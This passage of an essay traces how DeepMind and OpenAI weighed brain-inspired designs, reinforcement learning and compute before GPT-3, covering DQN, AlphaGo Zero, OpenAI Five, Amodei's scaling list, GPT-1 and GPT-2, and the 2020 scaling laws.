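To make that adjustment, the program needs something to compare each estimate with. It uses

target = reward + 0.99 × (highest value on the next screen)

Suppose the network gave "move left" a value of 5. The program moved left and scored 1 point, and the network now estimates that the best action on the new screen is also worth 5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so the first estimate was too low, and the program changes the weights to raise it a little. The factor of 0.99 makes distant rewards count slightly less than immediate ones.

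Drawing moments at random from the memory is called *experience replay*. Without it, the network would train on a stream of nearly identical screens and tend to forget what it had learned from earlier ones. In DeepMind's tests on the ball-and-bricks game Breakout, the system scored about 317 points with replay and about 10 without it.

The 2013 version of DQN beat earlier learning programs on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. The 2015 version played 49 games with the same design and settings. It reached at least 75 percent of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them, with random play counted as zero. It learned each game from scratch, with separate weights and about 38 days' worth of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past several dangers and fetch a key before scoring. DQN almost never came across a reward to learn from in that game, so it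 did no better than random play.

This was good evidence for combining deep learning with reinforcement learning. It is harder to say how much DQN owed to neuroscience. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, an article on DeepMind's website, describe rats that run through a maze and later, at rest, repeat the same sequence of brain activity. They present DQN's replay as an imitation of this, and it does match what Hassabis proposed in 2010. But Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist, had already described experience replay in 1992 as a way for a learning program to make more use of its experience, and DeepMind's 2013 paper cites him for it. Neuroscience may have persuaded DeepMind that replay was worth trying, but it wasn't needed to invent the technique.

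### Learning words in a simulated world

In 2017 Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind, including Hassabis, tested the premise about language in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*. They put an agent in computer-generated rooms containing objects. It saw the rooms in first person and received a written instruction such as "pick the red object next to the green object". It got a reward for reaching the right object and a penalty for reaching a wrong one. Nobody told it what the words meant, so it had to learn from the rewards which feature of the scene "red" referred to.

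The agent learned, and it could carry out some instructions it had never received. After learning a colour word and a shape word separately, it could find an object described by a new combination of the two. It also learned new words faster once it knew some. These are the results one would hope for if grounding is a good way to learn what words mean.

But the agent learned almost nothing from reward alone. It made progress only when the researchers also trained it to predict, for example, what it would see next or which words went with the scene in front of it. The agent could learn from its prediction errors at every moment, while the reward came only once, at the end of an attempt. For the harder tasks, it also had to train on easier ones first. So much of the learning came from prediction, even in an experiment designed to show that language should be learned through action.

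The experiment also couldn't test whether grounding was *necessary*. It showed that an agent in a simulated room could learn the meanings of a small set of words for things like shapes and colours. To show that text alone wasn't enough, someone would have had to train a large model on text and find that it failed. OpenAI trained such models over the next three years, and they failed much less than the premise implied.

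### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, had first learned to imitate moves from human games. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind removed this stage in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and random play.

A single deep network took the board position as input and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. A search program used these to explore how the game might continue, and generally found better moves than the network did alone. After each game, the training program adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the moves chosen by the search, and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

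After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee and won 100 games to none. The team also trained a similar network on human games, and it was better at predicting professionals' moves but weaker at Go.

AlphaGo Zero's result must have struck anyone at DeepMind who wondered whether machines should learn from records of human behaviour. Imitating people was unnecessary in Go, and at the highest level it was a handicap. However, AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator, since the rules of Go determine exactly what each move does, and every game ended with a clear winner. Conversation, law and medicine have no comparable simulator and no simple rule for judging success. In those areas, people's writing is the most readily available record of what works. The result was therefore only weak evidence against learning from text, although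 it was strong evidence that machines can master problems like Go without human examples.

AlphaGo Zero was much stronger than its predecessor, even though it was simpler, with one network instead of two and no training on human games. This result was also awkward for the view that progress comes from adding parts.

### Did DeepMind hold only the weak scaling hypothesis?

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen attributes DeepMind's failure to build GPT-3 to its belief that researchers would have to reproduce the abilities of a mammal's brain module by module. He expected this to take DeepMind another decade or two of steady work. DeepMind would spend heavily on scale once somebody had found a design that could use it, as it did for Go and StarCraft, but it would not bet everything on scale in advance.

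Branwen describes this belief partly with two phrases from Legg's 2009 post, "find the right algorithms" and "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms." The phrases are good evidence of what Legg thought then, but he wrote them on his personal blog before DeepMind existed, and Branwen uses them to describe a large laboratory in 2020.

Later evidence supports him, though. The 2017 paper, whose first author ran the company, describes the brain as modular and rejects the uniform network, which comes close to stating the weak hypothesis. Branwen's own example is Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020. It was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a common Atari test, including Montezuma's Revenge. DeepMind's researchers had developed it from DQN by adding separate mechanisms for exploration and memory over several years, much as one would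 expect under the weak hypothesis. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography quotes it as reporting that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence".

Some evidence points the other way, including work by Matthew Botvinick, who co-wrote the 2017 paper. He and his colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train networks with a memory on series of related tasks, and found that the networks began to work out new tasks from experience without further changes to their weights. The team had not built in this ability to learn how to learn, and it appeared with every architecture they used. Branwen quotes Botvinick's conclusion: "In a sense, you can't avoid this happening." This is very close to the reasoning behind the strong hypothesis, although Botvinick was talking about one ability, not general intelligence.

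Other DeepMind researchers reported that making networks bigger helped. In 2018 Andrew Brock, then an intern at DeepMind, and staff members Jeff Donahue and Karen Simonyan published BigGAN, a program that generates pictures. It had two to four times as many weights as earlier programs of its type and processed eight times as many images at each training step. They wrote that such networks benefit dramatically from scaling.

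DeepMind also worked on language models before GPT-3. In 2019 Jack Rae and colleagues introduced the Compressive Transformer, which predicts text and keeps a compressed memory of earlier passages so that it can follow a whole book. The team cared about predicting text, but its contribution was a new memory mechanism, while OpenAI at the time was mostly enlarging a design it already had. *Language modelling at scale* (2021), which Rae wrote with two others, announced Gopher, DeepMind's own very large language model. Even then, his colleague Oriol Vinyals told Fortune (2021) that DeepMind saw language and scale as "part of a broader portfolio of approaches".

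Branwen also overstates how literally DeepMind took the brain as a model. In 2010 Hassabis rejected copying the brain's wiring, and in 2017 he said that whatever worked was fine. He also took compute seriously. When Musk tried to buy DeepMind, Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power, as Mallaby recounted at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, and he sold to Google instead.

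The weak scaling hypothesis is a good summary of what DeepMind's founders wrote about how to reach AGI, but it oversimplifies the views of the staff as a whole. Some of them had seen abilities emerge that nobody had designed, and some were building language models. Before GPT-3, however, DeepMind's leaders had not decided to put a large share of the laboratory's compute into a single language model, and the founders' premises gave them little reason to do so.

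### What Hassabis later said he had misjudged

After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Hassabis talked about language models with Mallaby over many meetings in a London pub. He said he used to ask himself, as a thought experiment, how much a system would know if it had read all of Wikipedia. He thought it would know quite a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass will smash, or what it feels like to pick one up. He then said that grounding "was the first thing I misjudged" and that "language is more inherently grounded than we thought".

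This is a later recollection, but it is unusually trustworthy because Hassabis gains nothing by admitting the mistake and records from the time match his account. The business plan dismissed the idea that language is intelligence expressed, and in the 2010 interview he used the heaviness of an object as an example of what machines couldn't learn.

His explanation of *why* he was wrong is less convincing. He told Mallaby that language models learn to be grounded from the feedback of people who test them, because those people have experienced the world. Such feedback did help turn a language model into ChatGPT. But GPT-3 was trained without it, and in 2020 its output already reflected a great deal of knowledge about the world. A simpler explanation is that people write about experiences such as dropping a glass. Billions of such sentences contain much of what one would learn by dropping a glass,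 though perhaps not how heavy it feels in the hand.

Hassabis also admitted to a second error, which was overestimating the range of possible human behaviour. He would once have guessed that it was practically infinite, perhaps 10^50 bits of information. He now puts it nearer 10^13, because the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet seem to cover most of it. The comparison is loose, since counting the words people have written doesn't measure the range of things they can do. He says he would have expected a model trained on all those words to be "pathetic", and to show that researchers were still many orders of magnitude short of the data they needed. Someone who expects that has a good reason not to fund the experiment, even if he is sure that neural networks are the way to general AI.

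Hassabis changed his mind about how much a machine can learn from text, but he still expects general AI to need a model of the world that it can act in. In comments on the video generator Veo 3, reported in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis says world models are making progress*, he wrote that building world models, internal simulations that a system can use to predict the results of its actions, "has always been the plan" for reaching AGI. There is evidence for this from at least as early as 2017, when the article on DeepMind's website described imagination as using a model of the world to plan ahead, as someone does when deciding what to pack for a holiday. Legg's 2009 post also lists learning with such a model as one of the brain's useful features.

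## The bet on compute at OpenAI

OpenAI started in December 2015 with a research programme much like DeepMind's. Its researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, in games and on a robot hand, and its founders thought that general AI would require new ideas. Greg Brockman recalled on OpenAI's podcast (2025) that they at first gave little thought to compute and expected to reach AGI by putting the right concepts together. In 2017, he said, they noticed that their best results came from scale.

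Brockman said this while announcing an enormous order of custom chips, so he had reason to present scale as OpenAI's great discovery. The emails that came out through Musk's lawsuit are better evidence. OpenAI published some of them in 2024, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines these with others from the court case. OpenAI chose the emails it published to show that it had needed billions of dollars, so any bias in its selection probably exaggerates the founders' interest in compute.

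### Ideas before hardware

The emails support Brockman's account of the early days. In February 2016 Musk wrote that he was surprised how long the field was taking to get machines to understand concepts. Sutskever replied that this was only one of several unsolved problems, along with learning from unlabelled data, applying what was learned on one task to another, and learning continually. "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas," he wrote. He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He thought large clusters of machines were well worth having, but less important than the talented people who produce ideas.

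OpenAI still wanted compute. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million. Musk objected to a clause that obliged OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products, and Microsoft dropped it. The negotiations show that OpenAI's researchers expected to run a lot of experiments, though they could still have thought that ideas mattered most.

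A machine-written summary of a later Brockman interview, on the site Summify, describes a plan from a meeting in Napa before the laboratory opened. The researchers would solve reinforcement learning, then unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), and then gradually move to more complicated things. Text prediction is a kind of unsupervised learning, so if the summary is accurate, the plan included something like it from the beginning. The summary is weak evidence, but Sutskever's 2016 email also lists unsupervised learning among the problems to solve.

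### What changed in 2017

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI began with a simplified one-on-one version. Brockman told the interview series Cheeky Pint that the first small agent trained on 16 processor cores, on the desktop computers of the two researchers leading the project. He said that they doubled the number of cores every week, and each time the agent became twice as good. He said the same under oath at the 2026 trial. According to Lawler and Lopatto, he testified that the team kept expecting the gains to fade, but they never did.

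On 12 June 2017 Sutskever reported to Musk that every Dota experiment used more than 1,000 cores and that adding compute improved performance. Going from 16 cores to 1,000 takes about six doublings, so the email is consistent with Brockman's story. "Twice as good" is less precise, because skill at Dota has no natural unit and a win rate above 50 percent can't double.

In the same email, Sutskever claimed that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He explained that in the past a large cluster could run many experiments at once but couldn't speed up a single one, so a university could keep up with Google. By 2017 researchers could combine hundreds of graphics chips to run an experiment 100 times bigger without it taking much longer.

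A month later, in a longer account of his view, he compared computers to particle accelerators. Physicists can't discover how the universe works with an accelerator that is too small, however clever they are, and he argued that researchers likewise can't build AGI on computers that are too slow. But he wrote that several key ideas were still missing. Nobody knew how to make a system curious, get it to look for the deep causes of things, or have it use what it knew in unfamiliar situations. He expected researchers to find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware to finish each experiment in seven to ten days.

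This is close to the weak scaling hypothesis, and to what Legg wrote in 2009 about using faster machines to search for algorithms. Sutskever differed from Legg mainly in thinking that hardware was the bottleneck. He wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI recalls that Brockman and Altman originally planned to raise $100 million for the whole laboratory.

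Sutskever expected to find the missing algorithm through *self-play*, in which agents compete against copies of themselves. The opponent is always at the agent's own level, so it is never too strong to learn from, and it gets harder to beat as the agent improves. In January 2018 Brockman still called self-play among many agents a credible path to AGI, and said that OpenAI's Dota player and DeepMind's AlphaGo had validated it.

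Sutskever's faith in hardware also made him too optimistic. In July 2017 he predicted that within three years robotics would be completely solved, AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem and regularly win programming competitions, and there would be convincing chatbots. He also promised that by the end of August OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, but it did not. By July 2020 only the chatbot prediction had arguably come true, thanks to GPT-3.

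At the trial, Sutskever explained his reasoning about hardware more simply, telling the jury that "you need the big computer because the brain is a big computer" (quoted in O'Brien 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). He was interested in how many neurons the brain had, while Hassabis, who had also argued from the brain, was interested in how its parts worked.

### OpenAI Five

In August 2017 OpenAI's agent beat the world's best players at the one-on-one game. The win depended on the researchers' interventions as well as on compute. In the first days of the tournament, a professional won a game by using an item the agent had never trained against, and the team stayed up all night to add it to the training. The new version played the opening badly but could bait opponents into attacking it, so the researchers combined it with an older version that opened well.

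The full game was a much better test of scale. An agent makes about 20,000 moves in a typical match, and the benefit of a decision in the first few minutes may only appear half an hour later. Researchers, including OpenAI's own, had generally thought games this long would require a new kind of reinforcement learning, such as one that plans at several levels. OpenAI instead trained OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, by running a simple existing algorithm on far more machines.

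The algorithm, called proximal policy optimisation, makes an action more likely if it turns out better than expected and less likely if it turns out worse. It also limits how much each update changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent retreats in some situation 10 percent of the time, and one retreat goes very well. With a typical setting, the score that the algorithm maximises stops rising once the update has raised the probability to 12 percent, so one lucky game can't undo everything the agent has learned.

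In 2018 OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2, on 256 graphics chips and 128,000 processor cores, where it played about 180 years of games every day. It lost to two professional teams that August. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions two games to nil. By then, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute over ten months.

OpenAI Five is good evidence that long-range strategy doesn't need its own algorithm. This counts against the weak hypothesis, at least for games. But OpenAI's 2019 paper on the project describes a good deal of human help. The agents received positions and health as numbers instead of reading the screen, used 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and relied on a script to make purchases. The researchers also designed small rewards for intermediate achievements. Doubling the number of machines made training faster,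 but less than twice as fast.

Another problem for the strong hypothesis is that OpenAI Five could only play Dota. More compute had made it better at the game, but there was no reason to expect that even more would give it unrelated skills, such as answering questions. To get other abilities from scale, researchers would have to train models on something broader than one game.

### Amodei's seven factors

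In 2023, Dario Amodei told Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* that he had formed his view of scaling gradually between 2014 and 2017. It began at the Chinese company Baidu, where his job was to build the best speech recogniser he could. He tried adding layers, training for longer and using more data, and each change brought the same steady improvement. He thinks he was lucky, because a post-doc would have had to invent something clever.

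Amodei was the first author of Baidu's 2015 Deep Speech 2 paper, which reported that errors fell by about 40 percent with each tenfold increase in training data. He says he assumed at first that this was peculiar to speech, until he saw the same pattern in Dota and robotics. Many people thought robotics was a counterexample, but Amodei thought it only lacked data, and that robots improved in the usual way with the data there was.

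He wrote up the general claim in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", whose exact date is uncertain. It is unclear whether a copy is public. Amodei described it from memory to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, in early 2026. The document claimed that clever new techniques don't matter very much and that only a few things do. He thinks he listed seven:

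1. The amount of raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality and breadth of the data. Amodei remembers that a model trained on a narrow range of literary text improved at predicting that text, but much of the improvement didn't carry over to other kinds.
4. The length of training. If researchers stop early, the network has learned only the easiest patterns.
5. An objective that can "scale to the moon". The objective is whatever the training rewards or penalises. If it rewards an agent for beating one particular chess program, the agent has nothing left to learn once it wins every game. Predicting text is much harder to exhaust.
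6. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range. If each of 100 layers makes a signal 10 percent larger, it comes out almost 14,000 times larger than it went in, and training breaks down.
7. Conditioning, which concerns how evenly the error responds to the weights. If a tiny change to one weight has a huge effect and a change to another has almost none, a step that is safe for the first is too small to train the second.

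Amodei mentioned the last two together and only briefly, as ways to let the compute flow smoothly, so the explanations here are the standard ones, not his.

Only one of the seven items on the list is compute, and choosing the data and the objective can take a lot of judgement. The list also leaves out architecture, although Amodei accepted in 2023 that older types of network might have improved at a different rate because they can't look far back in a text. He could reply that a good architecture only removes an obstacle to learning, but almost any successful invention could be described that way, and the hypothesis would then be very hard to disprove.

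Amodei also told Patel that the document "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular". He had in mind robotics, separate attempts at machine reasoning, and the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo and Dota, and he accepted both text prediction and reinforcement learning as objectives that scale. By his account, the document predates Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" by years and states something very close to the strong scaling hypothesis, but it doesn't single out text prediction as the objective to scale.

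Amodei's view also goes well beyond what Sutskever wrote in July 2017. Although both men are now remembered as early believers in scaling, Sutskever wanted compute to find several missing ideas, while Amodei doubted that missing ideas were the problem.

### Sutskever on conviction

In a May 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, a few weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Sutskever explained why deep learning had taken off about a decade earlier. He said the field had needed labelled data, compute and conviction more than new ideas, a remark that Branwen quotes.

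His explanation is a fair account of AlexNet, which he helped to build. It is not a forecast of GPT-3, and it doesn't imply that general AI needed no further ideas. In his July 2017 email, he likewise wrote that neural networks had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware, and then listed what was still missing.

Amodei remembers an even earlier version from when he met Sutskever, just before OpenAI started. Sutskever told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that researchers should supply good data, give the network enough room and otherwise not interfere. It made him think that what he had seen in speech recognition applied more widely. But within a few months of that conversation, Sutskever was telling Musk that key ideas were missing, so he can't have meant that scale was enough.

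Conviction is also easier to admire once it has proved right. In 2017 Sutskever was just as convinced that robotics was about to be solved, but people don't cite that conviction as an example of what the field lacked.

### "AI and compute"

In May 2018 Amodei and Danny Hernandez made the case for paying attention to compute in OpenAI's *AI and compute*. They chose well-known AI systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and estimated how much each had needed for training. Where they could, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of training, assuming the chips did useful work about a third of the time.

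The two methods of estimating training compute give similar results for AlexNet. It trained on two graphics cards for between five and six days, which gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, while counting operations gives 0.0054. In general, Amodei and Hernandez hoped their estimates would be right to within a factor of two or three.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, and had grown more than 300,000-fold. It attributed this mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It said that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, and that the possibility of rapid progress made it critical to start working on safety and preventing misuse.

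The analysis measures the compute used to train AI systems, not how well they performed. It says more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance in many areas, but it doesn't test this. It also lists algorithms and data as separate causes of progress, and warns that massive compute sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms. OpenAI's claims here are much more cautious than those in Amodei's description of his own document.

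The figure of 300,000 also depends heavily on DeepMind, because it compares AlexNet with DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. The largest system whose compute OpenAI calculates in its appendix is Google's translation program, at 79 petaflop/s-days. If the comparison had ended there, the increase would have been about 14,000 times.

Later measurements, covering 2012 to 2022, found a doubling time of 5.7 months. At that rate compute still grew about 4 times a year, but the original estimate of 3.4 months implied growth of more than 11 times a year. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in May 2020 would have used about a million petaflop/s-days, whereas GPT-3 used 3,640.

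### AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3

*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives OpenAI's estimate that AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute. By that estimate, GPT-3 used only 1.96 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and OpenAI Five used less than half as much. If the estimate is too low by a factor of two, which OpenAI's margin of error allows, DeepMind had already used slightly more compute on Go in 2017 than OpenAI later used on GPT-3.

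In a July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that DeepMind gave each researcher 50 graphics chips for open-ended questions but had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. Those 5,000 chips were more than eight times as many as OpenAI owned. If he was right, this supports Branwen's view that DeepMind spent heavily only on designs that already worked.

The two programs also used their compute very differently. AlphaGo Zero used most of it to generate good training examples by playing Go against itself. Its largest version played about 29 million games, running 1,600 simulations before each move, to train a network with tens of millions of weights. GPT-3 learned from text that people had already written, and OpenAI used its compute to train a network with thousands of times as many weights and see what else it would learn.

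OpenAI Five is much closer to AlphaGo Zero in this respect. Its network had only about 160 million weights, and its compute went into thousands of years of play at a single game, Dota 2. Until 2019, OpenAI's most expensive project used compute in much the same way as DeepMind's. OpenAI's researchers had learned from Dota that scale worked, but the project gave them no evidence that they should spend the next, larger budget on text.

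## Predicting text as a separate bet

A researcher convinced by Dota of the power of scale could still have spent the next budget on harder games, robots or video, and there were good reasons not to spend it on text. The supply of text is limited, while a program that plays against itself can generate as many games as it needs. A text predictor also learns to imitate people, and DeepMind had found with AlphaGo Zero that the network better at predicting professionals' moves was worse at playing Go. Finally, anyone who thought that language needed grounding would expect a system trained only on text to understand very little.

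Text also had practical advantages. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) points out that people can express and check most reasoning tasks in language, and that there is plenty of text to learn from without labels. A text predictor also gets a correction at every word, whereas a Dota agent may play for half an hour before the benefit of a decision appears. But these advantages don't show that a program that predicts text well will be intelligent, a claim that depends on the pretraining argument.

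### The pretraining argument

Branwen argues that a program can keep reducing its error only by learning harder and harder things. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of a program that must continue the sentence "Jefferson was President after". Once the program has learned which words tend to appear together, it gives "Washington" a reasonable chance, because the two names often occur in the same passages. Once it has learned some grammar, it can use "after" to predict what kind of word follows. If it has also learned some history, it will give "Adams" a higher probability than "Madison", because Adams was President before Jefferson and Madison came after him.

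Each of these steps lowers the error by less than the one before. Branwen compares "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things" with the same sentence containing "she". Any reader would notice the mistake, but it is a single letter. Always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing them, lowers a program's error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether a person in a story is dead lowers it by far less. Once a program writes fluent English, the remaining reductions in error are tiny, but they require the most intelligence.

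This idea is older than GPT. In 2011 Ronan Collobert and colleagues, who worked at neither DeepMind nor OpenAI, compared two measurements of how predictable English is, in a passage that Branwen quotes. In 1951 Claude Shannon had asked people to guess the next letter of a text, and he estimated from their guesses that their uncertainty was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. For a 1996 program that counted sequences of letters, the figure was 1.46. Collobert and colleagues asked whether a machine could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" by closing the gap of about 0.2 bits between people and the program.

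The argument doesn't show that anyone could build such a predictor, which is why Branwen doubted it. Other researchers had further doubts:

- The training goal treats every word alike. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, admit that it has no notion of which words are important to predict. A model might therefore spend most of its capacity on trivia.
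- Children need much less text. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) puts what a young American child hears at about 6 million words a year, which makes 60 million in ten years. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 200 billion. Children must be learning in some other way or from something other than words, and researchers who believed in grounding had an obvious candidate.
- The returns seemed to be shrinking. In a test called LAMBADA, a model has to guess the last word of a passage, which usually requires understanding the whole paragraph. In early 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues noted that doubling the size of the largest models had improved the score by only 1.5 percentage points. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

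### Google's early language models and the sentiment neuron

Google researchers trained large language models before OpenAI did. In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le trained networks on unlabelled text and then adapted them to classify documents, which worked better than starting from random weights. In February 2016 Rafal Jozefowicz, Oriol Vinyals, Noam Shazeer and two colleagues, also at Google, trained language models on about 800 million words of news. They cut the best perplexity for a single model from 51.3 to 30.0. A perplexity of 30 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely words.

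That model had about a billion weights, two-thirds as many as GPT-2 had three years later. But the news collection was single sentences in random order, so the model could not learn to follow a story from one sentence to the next. Shazeer later helped invent the transformer, and Jozefowicz moved to OpenAI.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict each next byte, which in English is usually one letter. The network was of an older type than the transformer and had 4,096 units that kept a running summary of the review. Its training used no labels showing which reviews were favourable. The researchers then trained a very simple classifier to judge film reviews from the network's summary alone. The classifier correctly judged 91.8 percent of the sentences in a standard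 test, compared with 90.2 percent for the previous best system, which combined 30 models. With a dozen or so labelled examples, it matched some earlier systems that had used thousands.

When the researchers looked for the reason, they found that a single unit tracked whether the writer was pleased. On a set of longer film reviews, using this unit alone was enough to classify 92.3 percent correctly as positive or negative, compared with 92.9 percent using all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at its positive value, the network wrote enthusiastic reviews of products such as hammocks and trousers.

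This sentiment neuron illustrates the pretraining argument on a small scale. A satisfied customer chooses different words from an angry one, so the network could predict the text better by tracking the customer's mood. But the researchers had picked reviews because they wanted to study sentiment, and the results were worse on other text. On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, ten thousand times as many labelled examples raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and a program that counted common phrases did slightly better than the network. The network performed poorly on captions such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish".

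In April 2017, Radford and colleagues suggested making the model bigger, improving its design and training it on a wider mix of text, which is roughly what OpenAI did over the next three years. But OpenAI was not yet betting much on this work. The network trained on four graphics cards for about a month, while every Dota experiment was using more than 1,000 processor cores.

### ULMFiT, GPT-1 and BERT

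In January 2018 Jeremy Howard, of the teaching and research group fast.ai, and Sebastian Ruder, a doctoral student in Ireland, introduced a method called ULMFiT. They had far fewer resources than Google or OpenAI. They trained a language model on about 100 million words of Wikipedia, then on text from the task at hand, such as film reviews, and finally trained it to classify that text. On most of the six datasets tested, it made 18 to 24 percent fewer errors than the best earlier systems. With 100 labelled examples, it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many.

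OpenAI's first GPT followed in June. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described it in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They used a similar recipe but replaced the older type of network with a version of the transformer that Google researchers had already adapted to generate text from left to right. GPT-1 had 117 million weights and learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI then trained it a little further on labelled examples for each task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It set new records on 9 of 12 tests, and beat the previous best by 8.9 percentage points at choosing the right ending for a short story.

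GPT-1 was strong evidence for pretraining, but only weak evidence that text prediction leads to general AI. It still needed thousands of labelled examples for most tasks, and learning one task did not enable it to do the others. OpenAI estimated that training it took about one petaflop/s-day of compute.

In October 2018 Google's BERT did better than GPT-1 on most of the same kinds of task. BERT learned by filling in hidden words in the middle of a passage, using the words on both sides. This generally makes a model better at understanding text but poorly suited to writing it. *Multimodal Deep Learning* describes the result as a "gold rush" towards ever larger language models. So at the end of 2018 a researcher could believe in both scale and learning from text, and still reasonably think that predicting the *next* word was the wrong training task.

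### GPT-2 and broader text

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word, as it had GPT-1, but on different text. Its researchers collected web pages linked from posts on the forum Reddit that had received at least three points from other users. This gave them about 40 gigabytes of text on almost every subject. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, 13 times as many as GPT-1.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues then tested the model without further training by giving it a passage and some questions and letting it continue the text. It scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, matching or beating three of four comparison systems that had learned from more than 127,000 examples. It could also translate a little French, although the researchers had tried to remove foreign text from the training data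 and only 10 megabytes of French remained.

These results were surprising but not very good. GPT-2 correctly answered 4 percent of the factual questions in a test drawn from Google searches, and within about a year its CoQA score was more than 35 points behind the best system's. In 2019, a researcher could have seen the results as the beginning of general ability or as a curiosity.

Amodei remembered GPT-1 as learning little beyond its own literary texts. He told Patel that OpenAI's models started to generalise only when they trained on a broad sample of the internet. He also remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, which it continued by in effect fitting a line to the data. It did this badly, but nobody had taught it how.

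Amodei said this in 2026, but the earlier record supports him. In 2017, "Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment", the paper that reported the sentiment neuron, said that a model trained on romance and fantasy novels could not be expected to capture what matters in a product review. The paper's own network was trained on 38 gigabytes of reviews, about as much text as GPT-2, without gaining general abilities. It was much smaller than GPT-2 and of an older type, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the quantity of text alone was not enough.

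Model size mattered as well as the breadth of the training text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes on the same web pages. The smallest, about as big as GPT-1, correctly guessed the last word in 46 percent of the LAMBADA passages, and the largest did so in 63 percent.

### The scaling laws

Before paying for a larger model, a laboratory will want to know how much better it is likely to predict. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, where Amodei had worked earlier, addressed this in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (December 2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large datasets. In all four areas the error followed a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same percentage. Better designs lowered the error at every data size but didn't seem to make it fall faster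 as the data grew.

"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" matters for deciding who foresaw what, because it came out more than two years before OpenAI's scaling laws and covered more kinds of data. It gave no special reason to choose text. Language modelling was one of the four areas it tested, and error fell more slowly there than in the other three as training data grew.

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a much more detailed study of language models alone. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. (A token is a piece of text, on average about 0.7 of a word.) They found three formulas:

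L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

The symbols mean the following:

- L is the loss, the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen. Its unit is the nat per token, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.
- N is the number of weights, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of words.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
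- C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, assuming that the researchers use it as efficiently as they can.

Each formula applies when the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance. The exponents show how fast the loss falls. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a drop of about 5 percent. The large constants depend on how the researchers divide text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

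Transformers with the same number of weights had losses within a few percent of each other, whether they were short and wide or tall and narrow. The type of network mattered more. Older recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the text, predicted the first words of a passage about as well as transformers did, but did worse on later words. This is why the strong scaling hypothesis only applies once somebody has found a scalable architecture.

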